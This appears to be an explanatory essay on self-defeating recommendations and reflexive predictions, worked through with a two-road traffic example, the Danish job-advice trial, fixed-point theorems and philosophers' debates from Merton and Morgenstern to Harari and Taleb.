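# Self-defeating recommendations: when acting on a model's advice makes the advice wrong

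## What it means for advice to defeat itself

A self-defeating recommendation is advice that would be right if few people acted on it but is wrong because many do. The standard example is a tip about an empty road, which fills up when enough drivers follow the tip. This is part of a wider problem, in which forecasts about people change what those people do. Economists were already arguing in the 1920s about whether this made economic forecasting impossible. The problem has since become more of a practical concern, because navigation apps, job portals and AI assistants can give similar advice to very large audiences at once.

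### Two roads and one tip

Suppose that 100 commuters choose each morning between road A and road B. Each road takes 20 + 80 × (share of drivers on it) minutes, a rule that Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) used in experiments with people and AI agents (*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*). Today 70 drivers take A and 30 take B, so A takes 20 + 80 × 0.7 = 76 minutes and B takes 44. A traffic service therefore tells the drivers on A to take B tomorrow.

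The tip is excellent advice for a driver who follows it alone, who saves about 31 minutes. B then carries 31 cars and takes 44.8 minutes. If all 70 drivers follow it, B carries all 100 cars and takes 100 minutes, while A is empty. If exactly 20 follow it, each road carries 50 cars and takes 60 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching. The table compares each switching driver's travel time with what it would have been if that driver had stayed on A while the others moved.

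| Drivers who switch to B | Minutes on B | Minutes for a switcher who had stayed on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 76.0 |
| 20 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| 21 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| 40 | 76.0 | 44.8 |
| 70 | 100.0 | 20.8 |

The advice becomes wrong when a twenty-first driver switches, but drivers who compare their journey with the previous day's may not notice. If 30 of them switch, B takes 68 minutes, which is 8 minutes less than their journey the day before, though A would have taken them under 53. They arrive later than they did the day before only if more than 40 switch.

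### Forecasts that reach the people they describe

The tip relies on a forecast that road B will take 44 minutes tomorrow. If the traffic service doesn't share the forecast and drivers keep to their habits, it comes true. A forecast that reaches nobody who can affect the outcome is a private prediction. If the service posts the same forecast on a sign above road A, it becomes a public prediction, and the drivers who read it can make it false.

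Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this distinction to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and write the link between forecast and outcome as

y = R(ŷ)

where ŷ is the published forecast, y is the outcome that follows, and R is the response function, the rule that gives the outcome for each forecast the service might publish. If a sign saying 44 sends all 70 drivers to B, then R(44) = 100. If it sends 20 of them, R(44) = 60. If nobody trusts the sign, R(44) = 44 and the forecast is right after all. (A forecast that equals the outcome it brings about is a fixed point.)

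A self-defeating prediction is one whose publication pushes the outcome away from it, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction comes true because someone made it and others believed it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, quotes Robert Merton, who coined the term in 1948, as saying that a false belief prompts new behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". Bank runs are the classic example. An economist with a worthless theory announces that a sound bank will collapse, customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. Online recommendations can also be self-fulfilling. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a platform that expects a visitor to like a video will display it prominently, which makes a click more likely.

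Few real forecasts switch from true to false simply because they are published. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an election in which Smith leads by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Smith loses only if all ten coins favour Jones, a chance of about one in a thousand. An analyst then says on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones. This makes Jones almost certain to win but does not guarantee it, so a definition that required a guaranteed reversal would exclude the case. Kopec therefore calls a prediction strongly reflexive if publishing it is enough to switch its truth value, and weakly reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event. Most self-defeating advice is weakly reflexive. For example, a tip to take road B makes it less likely that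 B will be the better road.

A forecast can also fail before the recommendation based on it does. The forecast of 44 minutes for B becomes false when the first driver switches, because B then takes 44.8 minutes, but switching remains good advice for nineteen more drivers. An inaccurate forecast can therefore support sound advice, and an adviser who checks only the forecast's accuracy may reject useful advice.

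### How advice can be true or false

"Take road B" is an imperative, and imperatives are neither true nor false, so it is not obvious how the tip could be wrong. The philosopher John Searle proposed in 1969 that advising differs from requesting and is "more like telling you what is best for you". On this reading, the tip implies that B is the best road for the person who hears it, and that claim can be false.

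Searle later moved advising into the same class as requests and orders. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, rejects both classifications and treats advising as a way of thinking with someone about a problem that remains theirs, using assertions, imperatives and questions. The dispute matters little here, because Habgood-Coote still holds that advice, unlike an order, has to fit the facts about what is good for the listener. A parent can rely on authority alone when ordering a teenager to be home by 10:30, but has to withdraw advice against drinking more than two beers if the teenager can show that a third would do no harm.

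Habgood-Coote describes these as facts that hold before anyone gives the advice. That description fits crowded roads poorly, since whether road B is best for one driver tomorrow depends on how many others hear the same tip today. A footnote in *Thinking Together* allows for a similar case, in which a group has several equally good ways to coordinate and the point of the advice is to pick one. Giving the advice then helps make that option the right one, whereas in the road example it makes a previously right option wrong.

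### A definition and its limits

A recommendation to do X, addressed to a group of people, is self-defeating if three things hold:

1. X would be the best option for any member of the group, provided that few or none of the others acted on the recommendation.
2. Enough members act on it, because they believe it.
3. Their doing so makes X worse, for those who choose it, than some other option open to them.

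Whether advice defeats itself depends on both the advice and its audience. "Take B" is sound advice for 20 of the drivers on A but self-defeating for all 70. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, similarly argues that scientific theories can defeat themselves only in relation to particular predictions and to the agents who react to them.

The second condition is stated in terms of belief, whereas older accounts refer to publication. In 1963, the philosopher Roger Buck counted a prediction as reflexive if it met four conditions: its truth value would have been different if it had stayed private (or had gone public); its actual status, public or private, was necessary for the relevant beliefs; people believed it and acted on it, or would have; and something about the process was abnormal or unexpected. Harel objects that a forecast can be public for years while everyone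 dismisses it, and take effect only when people change their minds. Buck's last condition also fits recommendations badly, because a traffic service that foresees the jam its tip will cause and sends the tip anyway has still given self-defeating advice.

A harder disagreement is over how to tell whether a prediction has defeated itself. Buck's test asks what would have happened had the prediction stayed private, and Harel objects that nobody can observe that. Harel instead calls a theory self-defeating if its predictions were true in an earlier period and false in a later one, when people believed them, and if the reaction to that belief was sufficient to make them false. Comparing the two periods helps to exclude theories that were failing before anyone believed them, which must have some other fault. But it can't show that the reaction was sufficient, because a forecasting method may work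 for years and then fail for reasons unconnected with its audience. Ruling that out requires a comparison with people or places that the advice did not reach, which a randomised trial can provide.

Some failures resemble self-defeat but fall outside the definition. Advice can be wrong from the start. If the traffic service has mixed up its sensors and B is really the road with 70 cars, a driver who takes B loses half an hour even if nobody else follows the advice. Unrelated events can also make good advice fail. If a lorry overturns on B at eight o'clock, or a football match fills the road with cars, B would have been slow even if nobody had heard the advice. Kopec similarly notes that a prediction is not self-fulfilling if the event would have happened anyway.

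Self-defeating advice also differs from self-refuting statements, whose own content creates the problem. Examples include "this sentence is false" and "never follow anyone's advice" when someone offers it as advice. "Take road B" doesn't contradict itself, but it becomes false if enough drivers follow it to congest the road.

Harel also describes a scholar who predicts how many articles will appear in a certain group of journals, publishes the prediction in one of them, and is wrong by one article, the scholar's own. The definition excludes such cases because publication alone made the prediction false, without anyone believing it or acting on it.

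### Five mechanisms

People's reactions can undo a forecast or a piece of advice in at least five ways.

- Congestion: followers use up the room that made the option attractive, as on road B.
- Trading away an opportunity: people who hear that something is cheap buy it until it no longer is. Buck's example also runs through a market, with wheat growers who hear that a glut will lower the price, plant something else, and so prevent the glut.
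- Prevention: a warning moves people to remove the danger. Many scientists once expected the snow leopard to die out soon, and after conservation work the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared in 2017 that it was no longer endangered.
- Adaptation to a rule: a lender learns that borrowers with a certain savings pattern tend to repay, and starts to lend on that basis. Applicants then arrange to show the pattern, and it stops distinguishing the reliable ones.
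- Deliberate defiance: people act in order to prove the forecaster wrong. Harel, who calls such reactions "vicious", imagines growers who hold back wheat at a cost to themselves, to discredit the official who controls its price.

Congestion and trading fit the definition of a self-defeating recommendation directly. Adaptation fits it with one extra step, because the lender follows the advice and the applicants then respond to the lender. Prevention usually defeats only the forecast. The forecast that the leopard would die out was wrong, but the advice to protect it was good. Defiance makes advice false only when the value of the recommended option depends on what the defiant people do. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) studied consumers who respond to unsolicited advice by doing the opposite. When a shopper rejects a product out of irritation, the product may still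 have been the best choice.

### What sets the size of the effect

Three quantities decide how far a recommendation undermines itself: how many people receive it, what share of them follow it, and how strongly the outcome responds to each one who does. On the two roads they combine simply. The number of drivers who switch is

70 × (share who receive the tip) × (share of those who follow it)

and each switch adds 0.8 minutes to B and takes 0.8 off A, so that the gap of 32 minutes shrinks by 1.6. Twenty switches close it. The tip therefore survives as long as no more than two-sevenths of the drivers on A, about 29%, both receive it and follow it. A service that reaches every driver and persuades a quarter of them is safe. One that reaches half and persuades four-fifths of those moves 28 drivers, and overshoots.

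How much each car slows a road can matter as much as how many drivers switch. Suppose B is faster mainly because it is shorter, and each car adds only a tenth of a minute to either road. If all 70 drivers switched, B would go from 44 minutes to 51 and A from 76 to 69, so the tip would still be right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the corresponding quantity in machine learning sensitivity, a limit on how far the data can shift when a model changes by a given amount. When sensitivity is zero, predictions have no effect on what they predict.

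An adviser often does not know what share of people will follow the advice. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) models travellers who take either the route a planner recommends or a default route, which in the basic version is the shortest route when roads are empty. When the two routes are the same, the planner learns nothing about compliance because everyone drives the same way. The planner can learn how many people comply only by recommending a different route, and such recommendations are also the ones that shift traffic.

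The clearest measurement of how advice's value changes with the number of people who receive it comes from a labour market. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial among all recipients of unemployment benefit in Denmark, about 92,000 people. Some saw the number of vacancies in the occupations they were looking for, some saw suggestions of other occupations that might suit them, some saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the website. The researchers also randomly varied the share of job seekers in each region who received advice. Where that share was below 50%, vacancy information and occupational suggestions each raised working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. (Their short summary for general readers, IZA World of Labor's *Direct and indirect effects of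 online job search advice*, gives a lower figure, "more than 5%".) Where more than 75% received advice, those who received it did about as well as the control group.

The trial randomly varied how widely the advice spread in each region, so it can show how the same kind of advice performs with audiences of different sizes, which a forecaster's record cannot. The advice became less valuable as more people received it. Applications registered on the website suggest that congestion was the cause, because advised job seekers in the regions with the most advice applied for occupations where they faced more competition from one another. There the advice lost its benefit but did no harm, a milder outcome than in the example of 70 drivers on one road. Job seekers who received no advice were not hurt by its spread and, if anything, did slightly better where more of the others received it.

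## Reflexivity and "level two chaos"

In the Danish trial, advice gradually lost its value as it reached more people. Some thinkers go much further and argue that nobody can forecast social events accurately, because people hear the forecast and change what they do. Economists and philosophers often discuss this claim as reflexivity, the two-way influence between people's beliefs about a system and its behavior. More recently, the historian Yuval Noah Harari popularized it with the phrase "level two chaos".

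### Morgenstern's case against economic forecasting

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern gave one of the earliest versions of the argument in a 1928 book on economic forecasting, which he wrote at Harvard. He was criticising the Harvard Economic Service, which tried to predict the American economy from three curves for speculation, business and money. Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, quotes Morgenstern's central claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

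Leonard's *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (2010) reports that Morgenstern also thought economic data too sparse and too mixed for statistical inference, and the processes behind prices too irregular to yield more than loose laws. Those problems would make forecasting hard even if nobody read the forecasts. The audience's reaction was what set economics apart from astronomy, where predictions don't affect how the stars move.

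Morgenstern illustrated the reaction with a chase from Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes is on a train to Dover, with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. If Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on, and so on indefinitely. Morgenstern thought the problem became worse with more than two people, as in any real economy.

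Moriarty wants Holmes to guess wrongly, but wheat growers who read a price forecast want a good price and usually don't care whether the forecaster is right. The comparison fits only deliberate defiance. Harel models this as a game with two moves, in which a scientist publishes a number and an opponent who controls the outcome then picks a different one, so the scientist always loses.

Morgenstern himself later helped to find a way out of the endless chain of guesses. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), he and the mathematician John von Neumann gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes at either station, 0 if Holmes gets off early while Moriarty goes on to Dover, and −50 if Holmes reaches Dover alone and escapes abroad. Moriarty then does best to go to Dover with probability 0.6, and Holmes to get off early with probability 0.6. Each can know the other's odds and still gain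 nothing by changing his own. The chance that they meet is

(0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.48

Nobody can predict which station Holmes will choose, but Holmes and Moriarty could both read a forecast of a 48% chance of capture without making it wrong.

Morgenstern expected a forecast to make itself false, but other forecasters worried that a forecast could make itself true. In the summer of 1929, an assistant at the Harvard Economic Service noticed that the curves pointed to a sharp downturn. W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor, later told members of the university's graduate economics club that he had kept the forecast out of the published report because he saw nothing in business conditions to justify it and feared that it could itself damage the markets.

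### Merton's prophecies and Popper's "Oedipus effect"

The sociologist Robert Merton described both effects. In a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of social action, he argued that public predictions often fail because they become part of the situation they describe. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, and workers organised and bargained collectively, which slowed the decline Marx had expected.

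By the time of *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), Merton was more interested in self-fulfilling predictions than in their opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", which he left to a footnote. He applied the idea of self-fulfilling predictions mainly to racial discrimination in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left many of them with few other jobs, so they accepted work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists took this as proof that they had been right. Merton's evidence that exclusion came first was that Black strikebreaking had almost disappeared in industries where unions had admitted Black workers. That supports his account, although those industries may have differed in other ways.

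The unionists' mistake shows why a forecaster's record can mislead. Merton wrote that a false prophet will cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the start. Kopec argues more generally that reflexive predictions make it seriously difficult to treat observations as evidence for or against the theory behind the prediction. When people believe a prediction, their response can make it fail even if the theory is sound, or come true even if the theory is worthless.

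The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for any influence of a prediction on the event it predicts, whether the prediction helps cause the event or prevent it. The name refers to the Greek king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper considers a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Investors who believe the forecast will sell on the third day, which makes prices fall early.

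### Soros on markets

The investor George Soros made reflexivity the centre of a theory of financial markets, beginning with *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). In his account, people in a market try to understand it while also changing it by acting on their understanding. Prices and investors' opinions therefore partly depend on each other.

A property boom is his simplest example. Banks lend against the value of houses as if their lending did not affect it. But easier credit lets buyers pay more, which raises house prices. Higher prices make the existing loans look safer and encourage the banks to lend more. When lending slows, the same process runs in reverse. The belief that property is safe collateral is therefore partly self-fulfilling at first and partly self-defeating later.

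Soros expects errors to grow for years before they correct themselves, whereas Morgenstern expects each forecast to fail as soon as people believe it. Soros's theory is hard to test because it does not specify when a boom will turn. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) describes reflexivity as a possible challenge to the theory of rational expectations, in which people make no systematic errors about the future, but also as a topic of little serious interest in academic economics.

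### Whether only people react to predictions

Merton held that such effects were "peculiar to human affairs", since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Popper (1974) recalled in *Unended Quest* that he had similarly thought for a time that the Oedipus effect separated the social sciences from the natural sciences. He later decided that expectations often help to bring about what is expected in biology too, even at the molecular level. This mattered to him because he also believed that all the sciences share one method. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never removed the resulting inconsistencies from his work.

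The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum challenged Merton in 1956 with the example of a guided missile. A computer predicts that the missile will miss its target and sends it new instructions. The missile changes course and hits, so acting on the prediction made it false. Grünbaum asked how this differed in principle from the case of wheat growers who hear that a glut is coming and plant something else.

Roger Buck replied in 1963 that only a reaction to a belief makes a prediction reflexive, and that the missile obeys orders while the growers act on beliefs. Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, praised Buck's account of reflexive predictions in the social sciences. He still defended the missile example as a criticism of Merton, whose definition had not mentioned beliefs as Buck's did. Buck concluded that he and Grünbaum were "talking past each other".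 Harel agrees, because each man's definition had already settled whether the missile example counted as reflexive.

Harel replaces their dispute with two questions. The first is whether reactions affect only the predictions of the social sciences, and they clearly do not. If a physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and an engineer who believes the prediction invents a way to deflect the asteroid, a human reaction has falsified a prediction of physics. The second is whether only humans can react in the relevant sense. Harel thinks that anything with beliefs and goals could, including animals, aliens and AI systems, but that humans are the only such agents we know of so far. He leaves the status of AI to future research.

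The distinction between beliefs and orders matters less for forecasting than the philosophers' exchange suggests. The engineer who programs the missile's computer and the economist who forecasts the wheat price have the same practical problem because the outcome depends on the forecast. Merton's comet is different because no one can yet change its orbit.

### Harari's argument

Harari introduced "level two chaos" in *Sapiens*, his history of humankind. A level one chaotic system does not react to predictions about it. His example is the weather, which forecasters can model better and better even though it depends on many interacting factors. A level two system does react, and Harari concludes that nobody can ever predict it accurately. His examples are markets and politics.

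BusinessLIVE's *Rand’s role as a risk barometer* (2018), an editorial on the South African currency, retells Harari's main example, a computer program that forecasts tomorrow's oil price with 100% accuracy. In *Sapiens* oil costs $90 a barrel, and the program forecasts $100 for the next day. Traders rush to buy, the price reaches $100 today instead, and nobody knows what it will do tomorrow. The argument has three steps:

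1. The system reacts to predictions about it.
2. The reaction moves the outcome away from the prediction.
3. Accurate prediction is therefore impossible.

None of these steps involves chaos in the mathematical sense. A chaotic system follows a fixed rule, but tiny differences in its starting point grow until they dominate the result. For example, suppose we start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Two series that start at 0.3 and 0.3001 are still close after five steps, at 0.088 and 0.086, but after twelve steps they are at 0.554 and 0.147. Errors roughly double at each step on average, so predicting ten steps further ahead requires about a thousand times more precision at the start, but the forecast itself has no effect on the numbers.

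A system can also react to forecasts without being chaotic. Suppose a sign showing 44 minutes for road B draws 20 drivers from road A, while a sign showing 45 minutes draws 19. B takes 60 minutes in the first case and 59.2 in the second, so a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the traffic. Reactions do produce chaos in some economic models, where people respond strongly to each new price, but this depends on how they respond. Harari also believes that history is chaotic in the ordinary sense, in which small causes produce huge differences. That is a separate reason to doubt forecasts, and it applies to the weather too.

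The first step does not apply to private predictions. A trader who owned Harari's program and told nobody could buy a few barrels at $90 and sell them at $100 without affecting the price. Some public forecasts also give people little reason to react. A city that forecasts how many children will start school in three years is counting children who have already been born, and few families will move house because of the forecast.

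The second step does not hold for self-fulfilling predictions, such as a rumour that a bank will fail. BusinessLIVE itself describes something close to one. When the Turkish lira collapsed in August 2018, the rand fell with it, partly because the collapse changed what traders expected in other emerging markets. Traders who expect a currency to fall will sell it, and the selling pushes it down.

Even the oil example does not quite support Harari's conclusion. If the price reaches $100 today and nothing else happens overnight, it will still be $100 tomorrow, and the program's forecast will have been correct. But the advice to buy loses its value as traders act on it. The first trader gains $10 a barrel, while the last gains nothing because the price has already risen. Harari's example is therefore better evidence that trading advice can defeat itself than that nobody can forecast a price. There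 is a good deal of market data on such self-defeating advice.

The price may overshoot or fall back, in which case the program would need to publish a figure that allowed for the traders' reaction. Economists showed in 1954 that such a figure exists under certain conditions. Harari's third step would follow only if the reaction always moved the price away from whatever figure the program published. A determined opponent could make that happen, but traders who just want to make money have no reason to.

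Harari makes a more moderate claim in a text on the website of the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, where he writes that better forecasts cause more reactions. This is plausible where people come to trust accurate forecasts, and it does not imply that every forecast fails. He also discusses his prediction that humankind will try to overcome death in this century, and writes that if it leads people to choose differently and so proves wrong, "all the better".

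### What Taleb argued

Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan* is another popular book on the limits of prediction. *Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007) defines a black swan as an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explainable only after it has happened. The book makes a different argument and does not use the phrase "level two chaos".

The prologue comes closest to Harari in a passage on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Taleb argues that if the risk had seemed reasonably conceivable the day before, fighter planes would have circled above the twin towers, aircraft would have had locked bulletproof cockpit doors, and the attack would not have happened. He allows that something else might have happened instead, and finds it strange that an event can occur "precisely because it was not supposed to happen".

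Harari and Taleb both assume that people respond to what they foresee. Harari argues that a forecast will fail because people hear it, while Taleb argues that the attack succeeded because too few people predicted it or took the prediction seriously. If Taleb is right, people tend to prevent the disasters they expect, and the worst ones are more often unexpected. This does not mean that forecasts are usually wrong. Taleb also assumes too quickly that people would have prevented the attack if they had thought it possible. Officials can foresee a danger and still do nothing, or lack the means to stop it.

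Taleb's next example is the tsunami of December 2004. He writes that it would not have caused the damage it did if people had expected it, because fewer of them would have lived in the affected areas and a warning system would have been in place. A forecast of the tsunami itself would still have come true, since no warning could have stopped the wave. But people could have acted to reduce the deaths, so a forecast of the death toll could have helped to make itself false.

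Harari's second example resembles Taleb's more closely. He imagines experts in 2010 who tell Hosni Mubarak, then president of Egypt, that a revolution will break out within a year. Mubarak cuts taxes, hands out money and strengthens the secret police, and the revolution never happens. Foresight prevents the event here too, but Harari uses the case to show that revolutions are unpredictable, whereas Taleb's point is the harm that a lack of foresight can do.

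Taleb also applies the idea to business. If the recipe for a hugely successful restaurant were obvious, someone next door would already have used it and it would have become generic. Advice to open that kind of restaurant is therefore self-defeating.

In the book's later chapters on prediction, Taleb relies mainly on other arguments. He reviews the poor record of expert forecasters and borrows Popper's argument that predicting the course of history requires predicting future inventions. A Stone Age forecaster who could describe the wheel in enough detail to predict its effects would already have invented it. Taleb also discusses mathematical chaos, which can make even billiard balls unpredictable, though they cannot react to a forecast. He cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculations that predicting the ninth collision would require allowing for the gravitational pull of a person standing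 beside the table, and predicting the fifty-sixth would require allowing for every particle in the universe.

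## When a published forecast can still come true

A forecaster who knows how people will react can sometimes allow for the reaction and publish a figure that turns out right. Suppose a seaside resort announces how many visitors it expects on a holiday weekend, and some people stay away if they expect a crowd. When the resort forecasts f thousand visitors, the number who come, in thousands, is

R(f) = 80 − 0.5f

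If nobody expected a crowd, 80,000 people would come. If the resort publishes that figure, only 40,000 do. If it publishes 40,000, more people expect a quiet beach and 60,000 come. For a forecast of f thousand visitors to come true after it is published, f must equal 80 − 0.5f, which gives 1.5f = 80 and f = 53.3. A forecast of 53,300 keeps about 26,700 people at home, and the other 53,300 arrive as predicted.

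### The theorem of 1954

Two papers published in 1954 showed that, in a wide range of cases, some forecast will come true even after it is published. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). As Palacio-Vera (2023) describes their model in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, suppliers base their expectations partly on a published price forecast, so the price depends on the forecast. A very high forecast for wheat leads growers to plant more, so the price ends up below it, and a very low forecast has the opposite effect. If the price changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast in between will come true.

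Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections, where a forecast can move voters towards the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or the one who is behind (an underdog effect). In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues trace the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness.

Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if the forecast showed a tie, and each forecast point above 50 lowers that share by 1.5 points. A pollster who publishes 55% will see the candidate get 47.5% and lose. A pollster who publishes 52% will be right, because that forecast lowers the share by three points. With a bandwagon effect that instead raises the share by half a point for each point above 50, the correct forecast is 60%. A correct published forecast can therefore still change the result.

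The general result assumes that the outcome lies in a bounded range, which we can rescale to run from 0 to 1, and that it responds continuously to the forecast, so a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Under these assumptions, some forecast f* satisfies R(f*) = f*.

To prove this, let g(f) = R(f) − f, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast.

1. At f = 0, g(0) = R(0), which is at least 0 because no outcome is lower than 0.
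2. At f = 1, g(1) = R(1) − 1, which is at most 0 because no outcome is higher than 1.
3. Since R is continuous, so is g. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 0 must equal 0 somewhere in between. At that point the outcome equals the forecast.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the same argument as a drawing exercise. A square has forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, and its diagonal marks where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal if the pencil stays on the paper and inside the square. When a forecast covers several quantities, such as the prices of wheat and barley, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result to more dimensions.

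Both assumptions are necessary. If the outcome were always one more than the forecast and could grow without limit, every forecast would be too low.

The proof also avoids the endless chain of guesses that worried Morgenstern. Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a correct forecast is possible if a series of corrected forecasts settles down. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. The resort's corrections do settle down, from 80 to 40, 60, 50, 55 and so on towards 53.3. But suppose visitors disliked crowds more, so that a forecast of f brought 120 − 1.5f of them. Corrections starting at 50 would go to 45, 52.5 and 41.25, moving further from 48 each time. A forecast of 48 would still come true at once, because 120 − 1.5 × 48 = 48.

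### When the response jumps

Continuity fails when a small change in the forecast causes a large change in what people do. Suppose a river authority opens a relief channel whenever the published flood risk reaches 50%. A flood occurs 10% of the time when the channel is open and 70% of the time when it is closed.

| Published risk | Does the authority act? | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 70% |
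| 49% | No | 70% |
| 50% | Yes | 10% |
| 70% | Yes | 10% |

No single forecast is correct. Every figure below 50% is too low, and every figure from 50% upwards is too high. In terms of the proof, g falls from about +0.2 just below the threshold to −0.4 at the threshold, without ever equalling 0. (A forecaster who picks between figures at random can still be right on average, as Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.)

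The authority could restore continuity by randomizing its decision. Suppose the probability that it opens the channel rises steadily from 0 when the forecast is 40% to 1 when it is 60%. A forecast of 47.5% then comes true, because the authority acts 37.5% of the time and the risk is 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.475. But this would be worse for the people who live by the river. A forecast of 50% was false under the old rule but kept the risk at 10%, whereas the accurate forecast under the new rule leaves them with almost five times that risk.

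Critics have argued that jumps are normal in social life. In a 1998 letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, the physicist John Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A person either goes to the beach or stays at home, so turnout must be a whole number. This matters little when many people choose separately. If the resort forecasts 53,333 visitors, its formula gives 53,333.5, so the forecast is off by half a person. More generally, if raising the forecast by one visitor never changes the turnout by more than a few people, some forecast will be off by at most a few people. Barrow's objection is much stronger when one official decides for everybody, as on the river.

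*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a critique of Simon, makes the related argument that his proof depends mainly on a sociological claim. That is a fair description of the continuity assumption, because the proof assumes that voters respond smoothly to polls, and only evidence about voters can show whether they do.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to an economy in which people trade under uncertainty, so a forecast has to be right statistically. Jordan found that even a well-behaved market may have no correct forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

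### People and machines that do the opposite

The river authority makes the forecast wrong without meaning to, but a person could do so deliberately, and a machine could be built to do it. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green one. The box, which would be easy to build, flashes red if someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, and green if the prediction is red.

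Michael Scriven raised the problem in a 1965 paper which argued that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Philosophers now call it the paradox of predictability. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce it to a few equations. A predictor has to write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper before a voter chooses 0 or 1 in a referendum. Call the prediction P and the voter's action A. The predictor succeeds if P = A. But the voter reads the slip and always does the opposite, so A = not-P. The predictor therefore has to solve

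P = not-P

which has no solution. If the voter were a fatalist who always did as predicted, A would equal P and either prediction would come true.

This looks paradoxical if the universe is deterministic, meaning that its laws and present state fix everything that happens later. A predictor with enough information should then be able to work out what the voter will do. Rummens and Cuypers reply that it can, but that it can't tell the voter its prediction without making the prediction wrong. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it finds no solution. Everyone who knows this, including the predictor, can work out that the voter will choose 1. But if the predictor writes 1 instead, the voter will choose 0.

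More knowledge or a faster computer would therefore not help. The paradox doesn't depend on free will either, since a simple machine can produce it. Rummens and Cuypers argue that Scriven was wrong to infer that the available information could not imply the right answer. An observer outside the universe could deduce both the false prediction and the action that follows, but a predictor inside it can't always do so, because its prediction is one of the causes of the action.

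Ismael questions whether determinism guarantees a perfect predictor. Someone inside the universe could collect facts about the past forever without knowing that they had all of them, and a single missing fact could change the future. Ismael also connects the paradox with self-reference. A machine can't correctly answer the question "is the answer you are about to display 'no'?", but if we replace "no" with "yes", either answer is correct.

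Keeping the prediction private avoids the problem. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests sealing it in an envelope that the other person opens only after acting, or publishing it encrypted and withholding the key until then. Both methods can prove that the predictor was right, but they don't help an adviser, whose audience needs the forecast before acting.

A forecast that gives a probability can sometimes come true as well. Suppose we give Ismael's box a forecast that it will flash green with probability p, and it responds by flashing green with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 50% then comes true. But if the box instead flashes red whenever p is 50% or more, and green otherwise, every forecast is wrong. This second box has the same kind of threshold as the river authority. These boxes support Harel's conclusion that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible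 in at least some cases.

### Death in Damascus

A person deciding what to do can face a similar difficulty, because the decision may be evidence about which option is better. The best-known example, *Death in Damascus*, comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised because he already knew that their appointment was in Aleppo.

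In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book that someone filled in weeks earlier, using highly reliable predictions. The man dies only if the book names the city he is in. Suppose the predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever city he chooses. If he decides to stay in Damascus, he has strong evidence that the book names Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer. The same reasoning applies in reverse if he decides to go to Aleppo, so accepting his own advice gives him a reason to reject it in either case.

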